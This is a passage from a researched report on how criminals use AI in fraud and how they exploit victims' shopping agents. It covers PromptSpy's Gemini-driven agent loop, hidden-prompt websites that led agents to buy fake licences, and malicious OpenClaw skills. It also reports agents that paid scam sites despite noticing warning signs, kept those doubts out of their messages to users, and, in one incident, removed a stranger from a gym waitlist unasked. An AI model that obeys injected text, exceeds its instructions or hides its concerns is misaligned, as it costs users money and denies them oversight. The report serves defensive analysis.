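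Anthropic also reported a service that sold synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal details. It says Claude helped with parts of the service's infrastructure, so Claude seems to have been used for building here too. But the report's list of techniques repeats the card shop's list word for word, apparently by mistake, so very little is known about the case.

A third criminal used Claude to learn about potential victims and demonstrated the method on a Russian-speaking hacking forum. The criminal connected Claude to stealer logs, which are files of data that malware has copied from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each person had visited and drew up a profile of their interests and behaviour. Choosing targets falls outside the four kinds of AI involvement, but it could make all of them more effective. The demonstration showed that the method worked on stolen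 data, but it didn't show that anyone had lost money as a result.

In 2026, Anthropic found another card seller, a French-speaking member of a group that stole data from companies. The seller continued to develop a shop for stolen cards, partly with AI access taken from one of the group's victims. The victim was paying for that access, which makes the cost of AI even less of an obstacle than in the furniture example, at least until someone notices the charges.

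### North Korean remote workers

North Korea earns money by placing workers in remote technology jobs under false identities. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers relied on Claude at every stage. They used it to invent work histories, adapt CVs to job adverts, write cover letters, prepare for interviews and get help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code and to understand and answer colleagues' messages.

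Anthropic's breakdown of their activity shows that most of the help was with ordinary work:

| Activity | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|
| Building the visible parts of websites and apps | 61% |
| Other programming and scripts | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Server-side programming | 3% |

About 80% of the use looked like the work of someone who already had a job, so AI may matter more for keeping these jobs than for getting them. Using AI to write CVs and messages counts as drafting. The code is harder to classify because it was written for the employer's products rather than for the scam. Anthropic doesn't report that an agent searched for vacancies or filled in applications by itself.

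Anthropic concluded that the North Korean workers couldn't program or communicate professionally without AI. It could see their requests, and some of the examples it reconstructed are very basic, such as asking what a colleague meant by the "first picnic of the season". But heavy use of AI doesn't prove that someone can't code, since skilled programmers use it heavily too. Anthropic would also see less of the workers who needed less help. The evidence shows that some workers depended on Claude, but not that AI has replaced North Korea's traditional training.

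The claim that these workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies comes from earlier public reporting. Anthropic also cites FBI assessments that the scheme earns North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a total that includes workers with and without AI. Anthropic thinks each worker can probably hold more jobs at once with AI, but gives no count.

### PromptSpy reads the screen

The clearest case of criminals using a model to operate an interface is PromptSpy, Android malware that the security company ESET discovered in February 2026. It poses as a banking app and lets a criminal see the screen of the victim's phone and tap and type on it remotely, so a person rather than the model performs the main part of the attack.

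PromptSpy uses Google's Gemini only to stop the phone from closing the malicious app. Many Android phones let users lock an app in the list of recent apps, but the steps differ between manufacturers. Malware usually relies on fixed screen positions or button names, so it would need different instructions for different phones.

The process has the same structure as the agent loop in Anthropic's developer guide:

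1. PromptSpy opens the list of recent apps. It sends Gemini a written goal, the phone's model and a structured description of the screen, with the text, type and position of every element.
2. Gemini returns a short set of instructions in a format the malware can read. They say whether the job is finished, what action to take next, such as a tap or a long press, and where on the screen to do it.
3. PromptSpy performs the action through Android's accessibility functions, which the victim has been tricked into enabling.
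4. It sends Gemini a description of the new screen, along with the earlier exchanges, and the process repeats until Gemini confirms that the app is locked.

While this happens, the victim sees a loading screen. Gemini chooses each action based on what the phone displays, so this part of PromptSpy meets the definition of a computer-use agent. But Gemini doesn't talk to the victim, open the banking app or move any money. ESET calls the AI a relatively minor part of the code.

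There is little sign that criminals have used PromptSpy on real victims. ESET hadn't detected it on any of the devices the company monitors, and said PromptSpy might be only a proof of concept. ESET found it through VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files. Three samples of an earlier version, which didn't use Gemini, arrived from Hong Kong on 13 January 2026, and four samples of the newer version came from Argentina on 10 February.

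There are also signs of a planned campaign. ESET traced the samples to a download site and a fake Chase website with a login button in Spanish. A related malicious app carried the same developer's digital signature. Both websites were offline when ESET examined them. ESET infers that the developers wanted money and were targeting people in Argentina. It believes with medium confidence that they worked in a Chinese-speaking environment. It reports no known victims or losses.

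The model was also fixed in the code, so the criminals couldn't switch to another one without changing the malware. Google could interfere by blocking the Gemini account that the malware needs to lock the app, but this wouldn't remove the remote control from a phone that was already infected.

ESET also mentions Android.Phantom, malware that the security company Dr.Web had found earlier. It uses machine learning to recognise parts of adverts in screenshots and click on them, so advertisers pay for visits from people who never saw the advert. Unlike PromptSpy, it uses AI to carry out the fraud itself. But the AI only recognises what to click, and the fraud doesn't depend on winning anyone's trust.

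### The missing end-to-end case

The table sorts the main cases by how criminals used AI and by the quality of the evidence.

| Case | Kind of AI involvement | Most direct evidence | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | Drafting | Requests to ChatGPT and messages to an investigator | No figure |
| False Witness | Drafting, forged documents | Requests to ChatGPT | Thousands of dollars per victim, unverified |
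| Network near Poipet | Drafting, forged documents | Requests to ChatGPT | Thousands of dollars per victim, unverified; total unknown |
| Telegram romance bot | Drafting | The bot and its advertising | No figure |
| Date Bait | Conversing, drafting, building | Requests to ChatGPT and the API | Thousands of dollars a day, unverified |
| Fake dating apps | Conversing, drafting, building | Claude's messages and the developers' documents | No figure |
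| KT and 007TG | Drafting, possibly conversing | Code and workers' accounts | Customers took tens of millions; AI's share unknown |
| Card shop and synthetic identities | Building | Use of Claude | No figure |
| Victim profiling | None of the four | A demonstration on a forum | No figure |
| North Korean workers | Drafting, coding for employers | Requests to Claude | Hundreds of millions a year for the whole scheme |
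| PromptSpy | Operating, for one step | The malware's code | No known victims |

The fake dating apps come closest to a scam that runs by itself. A user could match with an AI persona, chat with it and buy more coins without any of the scammers taking part. Anthropic doesn't say whether any paying users dealt only with AI. Even if some did, no agent carried out the whole scam, because Claude supplied only the messages while conventional software arranged the matches and took the payments.

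Another case in the same report may involve AI operating computers. A Russian-speaking criminal group ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory". Bots filled in registration forms on exchanges and marketplaces, got past the identity checks and saved the accounts for later use. Scripts can do this work too, and Anthropic doesn't say whether a model chose the bots' actions or what the group did with the accounts.

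No public report seems to show OpenClaw or another general-purpose computer-use agent running a fraud. The closest OpenClaw incident did not involve a criminal. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian man who asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book him a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list without being asked to. The agent harmed a stranger to reach its user's goal, but it didn't trick anyone into paying.

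Criminals have used agents to break into computer systems. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thieves used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated the work, sometimes for hours or days with little supervision. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. These intrusions show that some criminals can manage agents on long tasks, but the tasks were not scams.

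The Associated Press reported that many people in cybersecurity fear fully automated scams will soon be commonplace. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told its reporters that "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore". He was predicting where the industry was heading, and the same investigation described human workers who were still doing the typing under guard.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened. A small group could run an open-weight model privately, and a buyer whose patio set never arrived would report an ordinary delivery scam. A large operation on hosted models would be harder to hide. Anthropic did find the dating apps, but only after they had reached at least 25,000 people.

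## How much fraud can be attributed to AI agents?

Nobody knows how much fraud AI agents commit, because no official body counts it. Some bodies count reports that mention AI, but these can involve anything from a chatbot to a fake video of a celebrity. The figures are also too old to show much about agents. The latest American totals are for 2025 and the latest British ones end in March 2026, and several of the main consumer agents came out later in 2026.

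### Official loss figures

The table compares three sets of official figures. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, gave its figures in congressional testimony, summarised in Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The British total covers only investment fraud and comes from *UK victims lost £2.4 million every day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) by the City of London Police, who run the national reporting service, Report Fraud.

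| Figures | Total reported | Linked to AI | What makes a report count as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US internet crime, 2025 | 1,008,597 complaints, $20.9 billion | 22,364 complaints, $893 million | The complaint refers to AI |
| US consumer fraud, 2025 | 3 million reports, $15.9 billion | No figure | – |
| UK investment fraud, 2025 | 34,673 reports, £879.8 million | 956 reports, £9.6 million, for all types of fraud in the year to March 2026 | The victim identified AI |

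The two American totals overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. The FTC collects reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

The FBI began recording references to AI only in 2025, so its figures show no trend yet. Complaints that refer to AI make up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses, but the true share of fraud involving AI could be higher or lower. The count includes people who lost money to a fake "AI trading bot", even if the scammers never used AI, and it probably misses victims who didn't notice that a scam-centre worker had translated every message with ChatGPT.

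Investment complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion in losses from investment fraud. The FBI takes this gap as proof that many victims don't realise how much scammers use AI. That may well be true, since scam-centre insiders describe using ChatGPT every day, but there would be the same gap if most investment scams involved no AI.

The FTC mainly breaks down fraud by type, payment method and how the scammer made contact, as PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* describes. None of these categories identifies scams that used AI. For example, people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, according to the FTC, but that total doesn't separate losses to cloned voices from losses to human callers.

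*Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites a belief among law enforcement agencies that only 2% to 6.7% of fraud victims report their losses. It also cites an FTC estimate that Americans lost $196 billion in one year, compared with reported losses of $12.5 billion in 2024. Someone who loses a $70 delivery fee is probably less likely to report it than someone who loses their savings. Official figures may therefore be least complete for short scams that take small sums, which are the kind that suit agents best.

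### The 370% rise in British reports

Report Fraud's annual assessment recorded a 370% increase in reports that named AI as an enabler of the fraud, according to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*. The City of London Police give the numbers as 193 reports in 2024–25 and 956 in 2025–26, a rise of 395%, so the assessment may have used a slightly different count. Both percentages are large partly because the starting number was so small.

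The victims judged whether AI had played a part. They could recognise AI in a clumsy fake video, or learn of its use later from a warning. They would find it much harder to tell whether a person or an agent had opened the seller's account and typed the messages.

Investment fraud made up the largest share of these reports, and victims commonly described AI-generated videos in which a public figure seemed to recommend an investment. Others reported cloned voices, altered images, fake websites and chatbots. Scammers can produce or use all of these without a computer-use agent.

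If victims recognised AI more often, reports could rise even if scammers used it no more than before. Suppose scammers used AI in 10,000 frauds in each of two years, and victims recognised and reported it in 2% of cases in the first year and 10% in the second. Reports would rise from 200 to 1,000, or by 400%. A change in the reporting system may also have contributed. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, partway through the second year. The City of London Police intended the new service to give a fuller picture of fraud.

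Some of the rise is probably real. Reported losses linked to AI grew eightfold, from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, and AI-generated video has become cheaper and more convincing. But £9.6 million is about 1% of what people reported losing to investment fraud alone in 2025.

### Estimates from companies that sell fraud tools

The industry figures are much larger. Quinn reported that TRM Labs had found a 500% rise in AI-enabled fraud in a year, with "more than $150 billion lost". Quinn doesn't explain how TRM determined that a fraud used AI, or how many cases the 500% rise was measured from. The $150 billion seems to be a misreading of TRM's $158 billion estimate for illicit cryptocurrency transactions of every kind, not all of which are frauds or losses.

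Headlines can also link AI to a fraud total that doesn't measure AI's role. FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime* reports more than 444,000 cases in 2025 in a database run by the fraud-prevention service Cifas. That total covers fraud of all kinds, and it rose by only 6%.

Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, found that scams with "on-chain links to AI vendors" took an average of $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for scams without such links, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. An on-chain link is a connection visible in the public record of cryptocurrency payments. It doesn't show what the AI did, so the AI could have been an agent or a tool for making fake videos.

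Many scams in the comparison group probably used AI too, given how widely scam centres use ChatGPT. An operation could leave no link to an AI vendor if it used the free version of ChatGPT, paid for a subscription by card or ran an open-weight model.

The claim became stronger as it spread. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* called AI-enabled scams 4.5 times more profitable, although the figures are for revenue and leave out costs. Tom's Hardware called them "significantly more effective". Zawya reported that INTERPOL's 2026 assessment also describes AI-enhanced fraud as 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. INTERPOL's figure may come from Chainalysis, because the multiple is identical, so treating it as independent support is risky.

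TRM and Chainalysis both sell the kind of analysis they recommend. TRM says institutions need "advanced blockchain intelligence". In testimony to the US Senate, Burns Koven (2026) of Chainalysis urged the government to treat blockchain data as a foundation for understanding fraud. This gives both companies a reason to publish alarming figures, so outsiders need to know how the figures were produced before relying on them. The data may still be accurate, and few others can trace these payments.

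### Why higher takings don't prove that AI helped

Large scam operations have more money to spend on tools, so they may be more likely to buy AI. In the invented example below, a large operation takes $5 million and a small one takes $500,000, whether or not they use AI.

| | Large operations | Small operations | Average takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought AI tools | 60 | 40 | $3.2 million |
| Didn't buy AI tools | 50 | 950 | $725,000 |

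The AI buyers take 4.4 times as much on average as the others, almost the same ratio that Chainalysis found, even though AI does not increase any operation's takings. They take more because 60% of them are large operations, compared with 5% of the others.

The way Chainalysis finds links could add to this effect. When the company identifies more of an operation's wallets, it can count more of the operation's income and is more likely to notice a payment to an AI vendor. Operations it has mapped thoroughly would then tend to show both higher income and more links to AI vendors.

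The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* adds that the AI-linked scams made 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. It interprets this as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations, not the same ones before and after they adopted AI. The number of transfers also doesn't show what share of targets paid, because that share depends on how many people the scammers approached.

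Complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI involved an average loss of $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 for all complaints. The FBI gives the type of crime for 13,496 of the 22,364 AI complaints, and these had a higher average loss of about $59,200. Investment fraud, which is unusually costly, made up 32% of them but only 7% of all complaints. If each of these AI complaints had involved the average loss for all complaints of its type, their average would still have been about $49,400. By this rough estimate, the mix of crimes accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between $20,700 and $59,200.

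Investment complaints that mentioned AI had higher losses than investment complaints in general ($145,100 compared with $118,500), but romance complaints that mentioned it had lower losses than romance complaints in general ($30,400 compared with $40,100). The investment figures don't show that AI raised the losses, since people who lose more may investigate more carefully and write longer complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

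Better evidence would come from a study that followed the same scam operations before and after they started using AI and compared them with similar operations that didn't use it. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

### What criminals discuss

Criminal forums offer evidence that doesn't depend on victims or AI providers. Hughes and colleagues, working with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, collected 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025 and contained AI-related words. Two people analysed 3,203 of these threads, and one of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The team later extended the collection to July 2026 and examined another 575 threads.

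They found "almost no discussion at all of agents" for running the logistics of cybercrime. Nobody seemed to be selling AI services for tasks such as managing servers or cashing out. In 2026, forum members began to discuss agents a little more, mostly for dull administrative work and for running bots, and they also talked more about phone farms. These are collections of real phones that help bots get past platforms' device checks.

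The forums contained some evidence of automated conversation. One user had seen others give an AI model a profile, pictures and videos and let it handle messages itself, but said a complicated question would expose it. Others thought contact with a real person was becoming more valuable as chatbots spread.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if agents were working well for criminals, people would be selling tools or sharing guides by now, as they did with earlier technologies. Their advice to policymakers and the police is "don't panic". This is a reasonable conclusion about public forums, but their own findings weaken the argument about missing sellers. When forum members asked for bots that could browse marketplaces like a human, others generally told them to use legitimate companies' agents. Criminals have little reason to buy a special tool if an ordinary subscription is enough.

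The other finding is that discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign that the methods had started to work. A lack of discussion can therefore follow success as well as failure. But the forums haven't yet had a comparable burst of discussion about agents, so failure or lack of interest remains the likelier explanation for how little they are discussed.

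*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with different data, 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, up to January 2026. The study sorted the communities into six stages, from acquiring technical skills to laundering money. Discussion of generative AI was concentrated where people exchanged knowledge. It appeared only eight times in the execution and laundering stages.

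Those two stages had one community each, and together the two communities wrote less than 5% of the posts and comments, so a low number for those stages is partly to be expected. The forum's content also overrepresents its most active members. Sundriyal and colleagues found that 8.8% of users produced 48.4% of the content, and someone who had quietly automated a profitable scam would have little reason to post that much.

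Both studies cover forums that anyone can join, so they reveal little about closed groups or scam centres. They are good evidence that agents haven't become a common tool for small-time fraudsters who post publicly.

### What the missing cases show

The absence of a public end-to-end case is hard to interpret. Providers see only the use of their own models, victims see only the conversation, and privately run open-weight models leave no record with any provider. Even when a scam centre uses a hosted model, the provider may see only an intermediary, because scam centres also get AI through other companies' software (C4ADS, 2026).

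The lack of publicly reported cases is fairly good evidence against a large number of easily traced agent-run scams, but poor evidence against a few hidden ones. Suppose each large operation has a 5% chance of appearing in a public report, independently of the others. With ten operations, there would be about a 60% chance that none had appeared. With 100, that chance would fall to 0.6%, but it would be about 37% if each operation had only a 1% chance of being reported. Operations that avoid detection in the same way, such as by running open-weight models privately, would be more likely to all stay hidden than this calculation suggests.

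If agent-run scams were common, they would still leave signs that don't depend on a provider's records:

| Expected sign | Who could notice it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger demand for fake accounts and money mules | Researchers who track criminal markets | An active trade, but no known rise due to agents |
| Fewer job adverts for people to chat with victims | Police, charities and AI providers | The network near Poipet was still advertising such jobs |
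| The same odd mistake in hundreds of conversations | Marketplaces and messaging apps | No known public report |
| Guides, tools and complaints about unreliable agents | Researchers who study forums | Very little up to July 2026 |
| Agent software and activity logs on seized computers | Police | No known public report |

Some of these signs could have other causes. Demand for fake accounts would also rise if human scammers became busier, and a scam centre might stop advertising because it had found another way to recruit workers. Several of these signs together would be much more convincing evidence.

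A wave of furniture-style scams should also produce many small losses, which would lower the average loss. In the FBI's figures for people aged 60 and over, the average loss from goods or payments that never arrived instead rose from about $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. Complaints of this kind rose by 27%, less than the 37% rise in all complaints from that age group. These figures mostly predate the current agents and miss the many people who never report a small loss, but they provide a baseline for later years.

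Seized computers would probably provide the clearest evidence. An agent needs instructions, access to accounts and some record of its work, whichever model it uses. If police recovered these along with payment records, investigators could see which steps the agent performed, where people intervened and how much money victims sent.

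## How can fraudsters exploit their victims' own agents?

In the scams described so far, the agent works for the fraudster. But people also use agents to shop, make bookings and pay bills, and a fraudster can profit by deceiving or redirecting the victim's agent. The fraudster doesn't have to talk to anyone and may not need an agent of their own.

Suppose someone asks their agent to find a patio set and arrange delivery. A fraudster could exploit that agent in three ways:

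| Method | What the fraudster does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deception | Sets up a fake shop that could also fool a person | The agent treats the shop as genuine and pays |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a page, message or file | The agent follows the hidden text and, for example, buys a "licence" its user never wanted |
| Malicious add-on | Publishes software that claims to give agents a new ability | The user installs it, and it steals data or misuses the agent's access |

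These attacks also need different defences. A filter for hidden instructions would find nothing on a fake shop, where all the text is visible, and an agent that is good at spotting fake shops could still be running a malicious add-on.

### Fake shops

Fake shops already turn up in AI systems' answers. The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its website closed after the retailer Next bought the brand. Fraudsters then set up copies of the site. According to RUSI, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported in June that ChatGPT was including some of these copies in its answers to shopping questions. A person still had to decide whether to buy, but someone who had told an agent to order the shoes might have left that decision to the agent.

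In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites to test how agents behave on them. They ran the copies on their own computers so that no money or data could reach a criminal. The sites covered 26 languages and included fake shops, investment platforms, rental listings and job offers. The researchers gave each agent an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and checked whether it took the final step, such as paying or submitting a password. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way, to see whether agents avoided scams only by refusing everything.

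| Model | Took the final step on a scam site | Stopped and warned the user | Completed the task on a legitimate site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% |

Several of these are their developers' smaller, cheaper models, so the largest models might do better.

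The agents complied far more often with requests for payment (28% of runs) than with requests for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet (2%). Even when the user's instructions included a password or security code, the agents never submitted it. One plausible reason for the difference is that paying is a normal part of shopping, whereas a request for a wallet's recovery phrase is suspicious almost anywhere. On sites that took money for goods that would never arrive, the closest match to the furniture scam, the compliance rate ranged from 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 49% for DeepSeek.

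These rates could be too low for real scams, because every site in the study showed a warning sign before the final step, and the researchers had to add that sign to about half of them. A fake shop outside the study may show nothing wrong until the goods fail to arrive. The rates could also be too high, because the agents started on the scam site, whereas a real agent would first have to find it.

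The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done better. Guo and colleagues did compare five agents with 29 people, though on manipulative shopping pages rather than scams. The agents had much the same weaknesses as the people, at least for these milder tricks. Both groups avoided preselected extras, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided more obvious tricks, such as fake signs of popularity, more than 85% of the time.

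### Noticing a warning sign and paying anyway

In 45% of the runs where a scam succeeded (220 of 492), the agent named a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which according to the site wouldn't count towards the rental, but still paid it. Another noted that it had to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus, and then paid.

When agents expressed concern but went ahead, they usually gave the user's request as the reason (317 of 354 runs). Some treated a spending limit as approval for any unexpected fee below it. Agents that stopped often reasoned that the request didn't cover the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. The models' stated reasons may not be what caused their behaviour.

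When Wu and colleagues asked the models directly whether a site was legitimate, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. During a task, however, they rarely investigated. After the warning sign appeared, the deceived agents typically took only two more actions before the final step. The agent opened a page such as the site's terms or reviews in just 13 of the 492 runs.

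The researchers added a one-sentence reminder to the user's request, noting that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across the three models they tested this way, the average deception rate fell by 24 percentage points from about 25%, so the reminder stopped nearly all the scams. Task completion on legitimate sites fell by only three points. Fraudsters might design more careful sites if every agent came with such a reminder, but it is very easy to add. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

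### Hidden instructions

In mid-2026, the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns that used indirect prompt injection on public websites (*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

The first used a site that posed as documentation for a piece of programming software. Its operators filled the site with search terms so that agents looking for help with an error would find it. The site contained instructions, hidden from human visitors, to fix the error by buying a $3 licence key. The agent could pay by card, or it could send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and receive a fake key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the site also relied on ordinary deception. Zscaler traced it to a GitHub account with ten repositories that linked to similar sites.

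Zscaler then built an agent that could browse the web and make simulated payments, and ran it on the first site with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and didn't need approval to pay, so the test shows what could happen without those safeguards.

The second campaign copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as DeBank's official site. It didn't ask the agent to pay, but an agent or chatbot could recommend it to someone looking for the real DeBank. None of the 26 models accepted the copy when they could also see the official site. When they couldn't, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

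Zscaler didn't show that either campaign had taken money from an agent. The cryptocurrency wallet on the first site had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. Card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet, so some victims could have gone unnoticed. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses", but the entry is labelled as AI-generated and Zscaler's report doesn't support the claim.

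The scammers may have deliberately asked for small amounts. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested that requests for $1 to $5 are low enough to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. He recommended that a person approve every financial transaction.

### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users can give their agent new abilities by installing "skills", packages of instructions that may include code. Many come from ClawHub, a public registry that let anyone upload a skill by default. In early February 2026, security researchers reported that criminals were using ClawHub heavily.

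Researchers' counts of malicious skills vary. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Koi Security documented 341, while Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that the researcher Paul McCarty found 386. An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, judged 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) likely to be malicious. The researchers examined different sets of skills and probably counted some of the same ones, so the totals can't be added together.

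Most of the skills McCarty found deceived the user rather than the agent. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and persuaded people to run commands that installed password-stealing malware. Criminals could do the same with a fake browser extension. One publisher's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, but that doesn't show how many people ran the commands or lost money.

A few skills used the agent to carry out the fraud. *ClawdPwned* describes one that collected full card details and made purchases on its own. Another, bob-p2p, made agents buy worthless "$BOB" tokens and store the keys to their users' cryptocurrency wallets unencrypted, according to SC Media's *Novel AI agent-powered crypto scam uncovered*. Someone had promoted it on Moltbook, the social network for agents, so one agent's post could lead another agent to the scam. Straiker, the security company that investigated bob-p2p,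 says criminals are already exploiting this route widely, but the $BOB case shows only that somebody tried it, which is much weaker evidence than a count of victims.

Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. A shop or bank might then see only an order from its customer's usual account. ClawHub has since added a way to report suspicious skills (The Hacker News, 2026).

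### Would one trick work on everyone's agent?

People fall for different stories, but thousands of them may use the same agent, so a page that deceives one copy of it may deceive the others too. A fraudster could also subscribe to that agent and test fake shops on it in advance. If each shop independently had an 11% chance of deceiving the most resistant model in *ScamWorld*, the chance that at least one of 20 different shops would work would be about 90% (1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90).

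The argument depends on how consistently the same page deceives the same model. *ScamWorld* didn't measure this, because each agent had only one attempt at each task. DeepSeek's 35% could mean that about a third of the scams would work every time, or that every scam would work about a third of the time. A fraudster would much prefer the first, since a shop that worked once could then be used on everyone with that agent.

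Differences between models limit how many agents a trick will work on. Zscaler's hidden instructions failed on 22 of 26 models. But a trick that works on one popular product could still reach many people.

A company that learns a page deceives its hosted agent can fix the agent for all its users at once, whereas warning the public about a scam takes much longer and reaches only some people. People who run their own agents may not get the fix. For example, the two Llama models that paid in Zscaler's test are open-weight, so their developer can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

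Confirmation prompts give the user a chance to stop a payment. They should work well against the $3 licence, because the user never asked for one. They are less useful against a fake shoe shop, where the user expects to pay for shoes and the price looks right. The agent may also not tell the user about its doubts. Wu and colleagues examined 220 runs in which the agent was deceived despite noting a specific concern near the end, and wrote a message with its final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its messages.

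Finally, agents have to encounter the scam. For example, if an agent has a million users and one in a thousand sends it to a particular fake shop, the shop gets 1,000 visits. If the agent tries to pay in 28% of those cases and users stop half of the payments, the fraudster receives 140 payments, worth $420 in total at $3 each or $9,800 at $70 each. So even a widely used agent doesn't guarantee the fraudster a large profit, and attracting agents may require more spending than deceiving them.

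### Who bears the loss?

When an agent pays a fraudster, the loss could fall on the customer, a bank or the company that provides the agent. Existing payment rules mostly assume that a person made the decision to pay.

RUSI's December 2026 analysis uses the example of a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money. Britain has two routes to a refund, and neither clearly applies:

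- Banks must refund payments that the customer didn't authorise. But a customer can consent to payments in advance, so the bank could argue that the owner authorised this one by giving the agent the job. The owner could answer that permission to pay a supplier doesn't include permission to pay whoever tampers with an invoice.
- Britain's 2024 reimbursement rules for tricked customers also cover very small businesses. But they refer to someone who manipulates or deceives "a consumer", and they don't explain what happens if the fraudster deceives only software.

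Whether a customer can argue that a payment was unauthorised may depend on how the fraudster exploited the agent. If the agent buys shoes from a fake shop as instructed, the customer has a weak case for this but resembles an ordinary scam victim. If hidden instructions or a malicious add-on led the agent to pay, the customer can more easily argue that the payment went beyond what they allowed.

The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators could use the reimbursement rules as a model for payments by agents. It warns that the cost to payment firms could be significant because agents can make many payments quickly. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, warns that a customer who regretted a purchase could falsely blame the agent and demand a refund. Detailed records of the user's instructions would help settle such disputes, but they would contain a lot of private information.

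Some American banks have tried to use contracts to settle who is liable. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), updated in November, makes customers "solely responsible" for instructions from an outside AI agent and treats the agent's transfers as authorised even if they exceed the customer's instructions. In the shoe example, a customer who set a $100 limit could be responsible for a $1,000 transfer. JPMorgan and Bank of America have also warned customers that they could be liable (Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026)).

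All three banks also restrict outside agents' access to accounts, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America said its restriction would last until it had worked out who was liable, and that a person should approve money leaving an account. The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move a customer's idle savings to an account that pays more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year. The banks' concerns about fraud may still be sincere, but this commercial motive is a reason not to treat the restrictions as a measure of how dangerous agents are.

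Officials may not accept the banks' terms. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers. In PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Making providers liable would give them a strong reason to add reminders like the one that worked in *ScamWorld*. It wouldn't help users whose agents did exactly what they asked but bought from a fake shop.

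An agent's payment may also involve several companies, including the AI provider, a digital wallet, the bank and the shop. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* warns that each could claim to be only a technical intermediary, leaving the customer with nobody to claim from. Few customers would go to court over a loss of $3 or $70 to find out which company was responsible.
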